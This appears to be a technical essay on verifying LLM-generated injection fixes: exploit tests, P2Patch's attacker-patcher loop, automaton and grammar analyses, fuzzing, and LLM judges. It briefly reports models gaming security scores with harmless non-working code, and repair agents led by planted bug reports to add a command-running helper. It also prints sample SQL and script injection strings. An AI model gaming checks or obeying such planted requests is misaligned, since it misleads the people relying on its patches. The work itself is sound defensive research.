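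*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) criticizes the common practice of using CodeQL to judge whether a model's code is secure. Its example of command injection is code that a model wrote under a method meant to improve security. CodeQL reported nothing in that code, even with GitHub's extended rules. The paper also describes models that score well on security by writing harmless code that doesn't do the task.

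Researchers still use static analyzers to measure security, largely because it takes little effort. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, measure security mainly as the share of a model's valid outputs that CodeQL classifies as secure. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) covers more than 20,000 patches, too many to analyze by hand, so the researchers ran static analyzers on the files before and after each patch. These methods can compare models on the flaws that analyzers detect, but they can't count the cases where a change removed the alert and left the flaw in place.

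### Models that trust an escaped value

No study appears to have isolated cases where a model asked to fix an injection alert adds a sanitizer that satisfies the analyzer but doesn't protect the sink. So there is no measurement of how often exploits still work against such SQL, command or script injection patches after the analyzer passes them.

Such a study would need to collect patches with clean re-scans and attack each one. For patches that were still exploitable, the researchers could turn off the analyzer's sanitizer models and scan again. If the alert came back, the added sanitizer had been suppressing it; otherwise, the analyzer could probably no longer trace the tainted data.

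Some evidence suggests that language models can trust a sanitizer too readily when they look for flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a cross-site scripting vulnerability in Responsive Lightbox, a WordPress plugin. The plugin escapes a value with `esc_attr`, WordPress's function for HTML attributes, and then rearranges the escaped text with a regular expression, which undoes the protection. In 90 runs, no model reported the flaw. The researchers suspected a mistake in their test, so they retried the published exploit, and it worked.

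They then read the models' reasoning. The models that had examined this part of the code concluded that an attack was impossible because the input was already escaped. That may not explain every miss. The attack works only if the site's administrator turns on an option that is off by default, and some models may have assumed it was off.

A taint analyzer that lists `esc_attr` as a sanitizer would also stop tracking taint at that call. If a repair tool wrote code like this, a second model reviewing it could easily make the same mistake, so its approval would add little evidence beyond the clean re-scan.

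## Checks that can tell a repair from a silenced alert

The models missed the flaw in Responsive Lightbox, but the published exploit still worked. An attack is useful evidence because its result depends on what the program does, whether or not anybody trusts the escaping function.

### Exploit tests

An *exploit test* attacks the program and passes only if the attack fails. One for the order page could look like this:

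```
store orders 17 and 18 in a test database
request orders.php with id = "0 OR 1=1"
pass if the response contains no orders
```

The test fails on the original page and on the page with the patch that calls `mysqli_real_escape_string`, because each returns both orders. It passes with a prepared statement, because MySQL treats the whole input as one value and finds no matching order.

A test can reject a good repair if its input starts with a number. MySQL converts such text to that number, so a prepared statement given `17 OR 1=1` would probably return order 17, and a test that passes only if no orders come back would then fail.

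The attack also has to succeed on the original program. The standard attack `' OR 1=1 -- `, copied from a tutorial, fails on the order page because nothing closes the string that its quote opens. MySQL reports a syntax error and returns no orders, so the test passes even though the page has no protection, just as it would if the web server had failed to start.

Iranmanesh and colleagues guard against this in their repair system, P2Patch, by classifying each attack run as successful, blocked by the program, or inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test files count as inconclusive, and a patch gets no credit for them.

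### Why one blocked attack isn't enough

An adequate sanitizer has to work for every possible input, and an exploit test tries only one. Suppose the `orders` table has a `status` column and the test uses this attack:

```
input           0 OR status='paid'
original page   ... WHERE id = 0 OR status='paid'
patched page    ... WHERE id = 0 OR status=\'paid\'
```

The original page returns every paid order. On the patched page, the backslashes cause a syntax error, so the attack fails. The test therefore fails before the patch and passes after it, as it should for a real repair, but the patched page still returns every order when given `0 OR 1=1`.

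This happens with official fixes too. In 2016, the developers of the Java library plexus-utils fixed a zip slip flaw by checking that each unpacked file's full path starts with the full path of the destination folder. That blocks `../escape.txt`, the reported attack. But the check compares characters, so it accepts a neighboring folder whose name merely begins the same way:

```
folder      /tmp/x/target
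file name   ../target_EVIL/f
full path   /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The developers corrected this in 2025 by comparing against the folder's path with a slash at the end.

P2Patch looks for such gaps by treating each patch as a new target. One AI agent attacks the program, another patches it, and a separate program runs the attacks and decides the results:

```
find an exploit that works on the original program
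patch until the program blocks it
repeat up to four times:
    look for a different exploit that works on the patched program
    if there is none, stop
    patch until the program blocks the new exploit and the first one
run every exploit again, then the project's tests
```

The patching agent could succeed by deleting an exploit, and the attacking agent by weakening the program, so P2Patch restores any file that an agent wasn't supposed to change.

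Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs. In the 41 runs where the attacker beat a patch that had blocked the first exploit, it found 68 new exploits. Its success rate didn't fall steadily over the rounds. It was 41% in the first, then 37%, 53% and 50%, although only eight runs reached the fourth. The system didn't check how much a new exploit differed from earlier ones, so some may have been the same attack in another encoding.

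To score the final patches, the researchers wrote separate attacks that neither agent saw:

| Attacks | One repair attempt, no exploits | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 324 that the official fix blocks | 78.1% blocked | 84.7% blocked |
| 66 that the official fix leaves open | 42.1% blocked | 62.5% blocked |

These are averages per vulnerability, and a vulnerability without an accepted patch counts as zero. Most of the gain came from the repeated attacks. Giving the patching agent one working exploit had no statistically detectable effect on its own, and in one case it made the result worse, because the agent repaired only the route that the exploit used. Adding a single exploit test to a repair tool probably won't improve its patches much, although the test will still reject some bad ones.

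P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt. That seems cheap for a security fix, but it excludes the work of making each project build and run in a container. The method also needs an effect that a test can observe. The attacker never produced a working exploit for two of the 101 vulnerabilities, even though all 101 were confirmed flaws. With an ordinary, unconfirmed alert, a failed search could mean either that the alert was false or that the attacker missed a working exploit.

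### Calculating what a sanitizer can output

Another approach is to work out every string a sanitizer can produce and check whether any is dangerous. Klein and colleagues did this in their study of websites, using a method that dates from the 2000s.

The set of possible outputs is usually infinite, so the analysis represents it with an *automaton*, a set of states joined by edges that are labeled with characters. A string belongs to the set if its characters lead from the starting state to an accepting state. Take the function that deletes single quotes, `comment.replace(/'/g, "")`. It can output any string without a single quote, which takes one state:

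```
OUTPUT (accepts in a)
a  --any character except '-->  a
```

Between two HTML tags, an attacker needs a `<` to open a new tag. The dangerous strings are therefore those that contain `<`:

```
DANGER (accepts in t)
s  --any character except <-->  s
s  --<-->                       t
t  --any character-->           t
```

To find strings in both sets, the analysis follows the two automata at once:

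```
BOTH (accepts in a,t)
a,s  --any character except ' and <-->  a,s
a,s  --<-->                             a,t
a,t  --any character except '-->        a,t
```

The accepting state `a,t` is reachable by reading `<`, so the function can output a dangerous string, and the edges on the path to that state give an example. If the comment were inside a single-quoted attribute, the dangerous strings would be those containing a single quote. The edge from `s` to `t` would then need a single quote, which the function never outputs, so no string would be in both sets and the function would be safe against that attack.

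The analysis calculates the first automaton from the program's code using *transducers*, which are automata that write output as they read. For example, a transducer for escaping reads `'` and writes `\'`, and copies most other characters unchanged. Applying it to the set of all strings gives the set of all escaped strings.

Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2008), in *Saner*, used this method to check sanitizers in PHP programs. When their tool, Saner, can't model a function exactly, it cautiously assumes that the function can return any string, which causes false alarms. A second stage tries to confirm each alarm by copying the string operations on the path from source to sink into a small program, running that program on a list of attack strings, and checking whether an attack survives.

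They tested five applications with 2,188 sinks, of which 139 received data from a sanitizing operation. The first stage cleared 73 of the 139. The second found working attacks for 14 of the other 66. The researchers checked the remaining 52 by hand and judged them harmless. Analyzing each application took between one and 19 minutes.

One of the faulty sanitizers was supposed to clean a web address:

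```php
ereg_replace("[^A-Za-z0-9 .-@://]", "", $www);
```

The programmer wanted to keep letters, digits and some punctuation, including the hyphen. But a hyphen between two characters in square brackets means a range, and the range from `.` to `@` includes `<`, `=` and `>`. The sanitizer therefore keeps every character an attacker needs to write a script tag.

Saner can detect only the attacks covered by its set of dangerous strings. Its example automaton for cross-site scripting matches `<`, as ours did, and Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks on attributes don't need that character. On the order page, an automaton that matched unescaped quotation marks would find nothing wrong with `mysqli_real_escape_string`, but one that matched anything other than digits would catch `0 OR 1=1`. To choose the second automaton, someone has to know that the value should be a bare number.

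Wassermann and Su automated that choice for SQL in *Sound and Precise Analysis of Web Applications for Injection Vulnerabilities* (2007). Their tool builds a grammar that describes every query the program might send and labels the parts that come from users. It then finds where each labeled part sits in the query and checks whether the part can break out of that position. To show why this is needed, they use the same mistake as on the order page.

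Wassermann and Su's main example comes from Utopia News Pro, a PHP news system that checked a user ID against `[0-9]+`, the same unanchored pattern that failed as a guard on the order page. The query put the ID in quotation marks, so the tool looked for IDs that contained both a digit and an unescaped quotation mark, and found that they could reach the database. The tool handled applications of about 100,000 lines. When it reports nothing, the program is free of SQL injection as they define it, provided the tool has modeled the program correctly.

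### Comparing sanitizers

*Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) describes BEK, a small programming language for writing sanitizers. Because the language is limited, the analysis can represent a sanitizer exactly. Given an attack string, the analysis decides whether any input would make the sanitizer output that string, and produces such an input if there is one.

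The researchers collected four versions of a function that encodes text for HTML and paid freelance programmers to write three more. They then checked all seven against a public list of cross-site scripting attacks, to which they had added a few. None of the functions could output any of the attacks meant for ordinary HTML text. For attacks inside attributes, one function ruled out all the strings and the other six ruled out 93.5%. Those six let through `&#`, which begins a character code that the browser decodes.

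BEK can also determine whether two sanitizers always give the same output and, if they don't, find an input on which they differ. Comparing the old and new versions of the helper `escape_sql` would therefore reveal an edit that weakened it after someone had declared it safe.

The checks against the attack list took less than 40 seconds per function, but translating the seven functions into BEK took about three days. That much work is reasonable for a function with two hundred callers but excessive for a one-line patch. Hooimeijer and colleagues also wanted to model a browser's parser, which would have removed the need for an attack list, but BEK lacked some of the features needed.

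### Testing against the real parser

*Unit tests*, which run a small part of a program on its own, can use a real parser instead of a model of one. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws*, the study that found the flaw in iTrust, presents a tool that generates these tests automatically. The tool extracts the sanitizers between a source and a sink, in order, and runs them on generated attacks. It then loads the result in a browser component and simulates clicks and mouse movements, since some attacks need them.

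The attacks come from the grammar of the position where the value lands. Each has three parts, which for the iTrust button are:

```
';          ends the JavaScript string and the statement
alert(1);   runs the attacker's code
//          turns the rest of the line into a comment
```

Inside an HTML attribute, the first part would have to close the attribute instead. Generating attacks this way should cover more than a fixed list, but the method depends on how well the grammar describes real browsers, which also accept a lot of malformed HTML. Solving for an attack string can be slow, and programmers have to tell the tool which functions are sanitizers. The evidence is also thin, because the paper reports one flaw in one real application and a constructed example.

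A team can do something simpler for a database by *fuzzing* the sanitizer, which means running it on large numbers of random inputs. Escaping should preserve the text, so the database ought to return exactly what went in:

```
repeat:
    x = random text with many quotes, backslashes, operators and odd bytes
    y = the database's answer to:  SELECT '<escaped x>'
    report x if there is an error or y differs from x
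```

To test the order page, we'd leave out the quotation marks, because the page's query has none. The input `0 OR 1=1` then returns `1`, because MySQL evaluates it as a condition. Most random text causes an error, so the test would expose the patch within the first few inputs.

Fuzzing needs only a disposable database and a few lines of code, but the test must use the same quotation marks, character set and backslash-escape setting as the real program. It must also use the same parser. Testing PostgreSQL's faulty escaping functions against the server would have produced only a harmless-looking error, while testing them against `psql` could have exposed the flaw.

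Random inputs can also miss a rare failure that an attacker will look for. If 10,000 random inputs pass, we can be fairly confident only that fewer than about one in 3,000 inputs of that kind would fail.

### Queries that look for weak sanitizers

Some analyzers can report a bad sanitizer directly. CodeQL's query for incomplete escaping in JavaScript looks for code that replaces only the first occurrence of a special character, or that escapes special characters with backslashes but doesn't escape backslashes. GitHub rates the query's precision as high and includes it in the default set for code scanning. If a repair tool cleared an alert with `s.replace("'", "''")`, this query should raise a new alert, and GitHub's test harness would reject the patch.

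The query doesn't decide whether the escaping suits the database. As an acceptable fallback, GitHub shows a version that doubles every single quote. MySQL treats a backslash as an escape character by default, so an attacker could still do this:

```
input            \' OR 1=1 -- 
after doubling   \'' OR 1=1 -- 
query            ... WHERE name = '\'' OR 1=1 -- '
```

The backslash escapes the first quote, and the second ends the string. GitHub reminds programmers to escape backslashes where applicable, but it prefers a tested library or, better still, a prepared statement.

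Another CodeQL query, GitHub's *Incomplete HTML attribute sanitization*, checks where the value is placed in the HTML. It can report code that removes `<` and `>` from a value and then puts it inside a double-quoted attribute, even when a barrier hides the flaw from another query. Klein and colleagues found this mistake in a page that built a frame.

These queries add very little work because they run in the same scan. But they cover known mistakes in handwritten code, and neither would check a call to MySQL's own escaping function around an unquoted number.

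### Scanning again without the sanitizer model

An analyzer can also list every path on which it trusts a particular sanitizer. Let *A*(*B*) be the set of alerts the analyzer raises with the set of barriers *B*. The alerts that depend on trusting the sanitizer *f* are:

*A*(*B* without *f*) minus *A*(*B*)

The team removes the model for *f*, scans again, and looks at the alerts that appear. With Semgrep, the team deletes the function from a copy of the rule. With CodeQL, the team can leave out a file of custom models, but removing a built-in barrier may require an edited copy of the query.

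Suppose a programmer clears the order page's alert in one of these ways:

| Change | Ordinary re-scan | Re-scan without the escaping model |
|---|---|---|
| escape the value | no alert | alert returns |
| use a prepared statement | no alert | no alert |
| convert the value to an integer | no alert | no alert |
| rewrite the code so that the analyzer loses the flow | no alert | no alert |

The returned alert shows the reviewer the path to the exact query, where they can check whether this function protects a value in that position. It doesn't prove that the patch is bad, because the alert would still return if the query had quotation marks around the value, which would make the escaping correct. The last row shows a more serious gap, because the analyzer can't report a flow it no longer tracks, with or without the model.

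If a path goes through two sanitizers, the alert stays hidden when only one sanitizer's model is removed. A team that wants the full list of hidden alerts therefore has to remove all of its escaping models together.

For a whole application, that list could be long. Balzarotti and colleagues warn that treating every custom sanitizer as ineffective typically causes many false positives. Their results, from applications chosen for their custom sanitizers, give a rough idea of the workload. The basic analysis found no problem at 28 of the 139 sinks with sanitized data. Of the other 111, 14 were vulnerable, so a reviewer would have had to read about eight paths for each real flaw. For one patch, though, the list usually has one entry, which should take a few minutes to read.

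### Adding more analyzers

A second analyzer might follow a flow that the first one lost. Cao and colleagues tested this by running two other tools, ODGen and njsscan, on the rewritten packages that were still vulnerable but that CodeQL no longer flagged. ODGen follows data like CodeQL but has a different design, while njsscan matches patterns in the code near a sink.

Thirty of the rewrites were in packages where both tools had detected the original flaw. All three analyzers together missed 16 of the 30, or 53%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Nearly all of the cases were path traversal.

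ODGen helped less than its separate design might suggest. In the larger group of 43 rewrites where it had detected the original flaw, it missed 32 (74%), whereas it missed 24% of the rewrites that CodeQL still reported. Most of its misses involved code that parses a web address, stores the result in a variable, and later reads the path from it. CodeQL loses track of the data at the parsing step and ODGen loses track of it at the later read, so both miss the flaw.

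The pattern matcher, njsscan, caught more of the 30, but it missed 58% of the silencing rewrites in its own group and 48% of the others. Its misses therefore seem to have little to do with the gaps in CodeQL.

These rewrites contained no sanitizers, so the 53% figure doesn't apply to unsuitable escaping. A second analyzer helps detect unsuitable escaping if it has stricter sanitizer models, as the current version of Psalm does. If both analyzers list `mysqli_real_escape_string` as safe for SQL, both will miss the vulnerability.

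### Asking a language model to judge the patch

A language model can read the query around a value, so it could in principle notice missing quotation marks. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with static analyzers as judges of machine-written patches.

Researchers wrote 750 bug reports that each described a real bug but also asked for a harmful addition, presented as routine maintenance. One report led a repair agent to fix the bug and add a helper that runs any command stored in an environment variable. The patches often passed the project's tests, so the judges had to find the harmful part.

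| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| static analyzers | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| language model reading the patch | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| bug report, patch and analyzer findings together | 65.9% | 72.4% |

The F1 score combines the share of bad patches a method catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the vulnerable patches that passed the tests, depending on which model wrote them, and Bandit flagged 10% to 13%.

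The models did better than the fixed rules, but even the best combination was wrong about a third of the time. These figures may not apply to injection fixes, because Trad and colleagues planted the flaws deliberately and none of their five types was SQL injection. The best method also screened the bug reports for suspicious requests, and an honest repair of a CodeQL alert involves no such request. A failed fix may be harder to spot than a planted command, because the function it calls is a real security function, as in Responsive Lightbox.

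The model might be more useful for proposing attacks. If it flags the escaping as inadequate, it can supply an attack input, and running that input shows whether it gets through. P2Patch does roughly this.

### Fixes that are easier to check

Prepared statements simplify these checks because the value never becomes part of the SQL text. A reviewer only has to check that no outside data gets into the SQL text, rather than judge whether a function is adequate for every possible input. Taint analysis can do that check without trusting a sanitizer.

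Calling the right function isn't enough by itself. This line prepares a statement and is as vulnerable as the original:

```php
$stmt = mysqli_prepare($db, "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " . $id);
```

A placeholder can also stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. Caller C in the back-office program lets the user choose the column to sort by. Writing `ORDER BY ?` would make the database sort by a fixed piece of text, which doesn't sort the orders at all. A safe PHP version chooses from names that the programmer wrote:

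```php
$columns = ['date' => 'created_at', 'total' => 'total'];
$column  = $columns[$_GET['sort']] ?? 'created_at';
$sql     = "SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY " . $column;
```

The visitor's text never enters the query, so the reviewer has only two column names to check.

For commands, the equivalent of a prepared statement is an argument list. The program starts `grep` directly and passes each argument separately, so there is no shell to misread a quotation mark or semicolon:

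```c
char *args[] = {"grep", "--", word, "orders.log", NULL};
execvp("grep", args);
```

The `--` is still necessary to prevent argument injection, because an argument list guarantees only that the word arrives as one argument. If the program is a shell or another interpreter, it may run that argument as code, which brings back the original problem.

### The order page again

The checks would give the following results for two changes to the order page, the patch that escapes the unquoted number and a correct prepared statement.

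| Check | Escaping patch | Prepared statement |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary re-scan that trusts the function | accepts | accepts |
| exploit test with `0 OR 1=1` | rejects | accepts |
| exploit test with `0 OR status='paid'` | accepts | accepts |
| new attacks on the patched page, as in P2Patch | probably rejects | accepts |
| automaton that looks for unescaped quotes | accepts | no sanitizer to check |
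| automaton that looks for anything but digits | rejects | no sanitizer to check |
| Wassermann and Su's grammar analysis | rejects | accepts |
| tests generated from a SQL grammar | reject | accept |
| fuzzing against MySQL without quotation marks | rejects | no sanitizer to check |
| CodeQL's incomplete-sanitization queries | don't apply | don't apply |
| re-scan without the escaping model | alert returns | no alert |
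| second analyzer | rejects only if it considers quotation marks | accepts |
| language model as judge | uncertain | probably accepts |

For a single patch like this one, I expect the re-scan without the escaping model and one exploit test to be the most useful checks for the effort. The returned alert points the reviewer to a query with no quotation marks around the value, which suggests an attack that doesn't need any. The reviewer can then request order `0 OR 1=1` and check whether the page returns everyone's orders.
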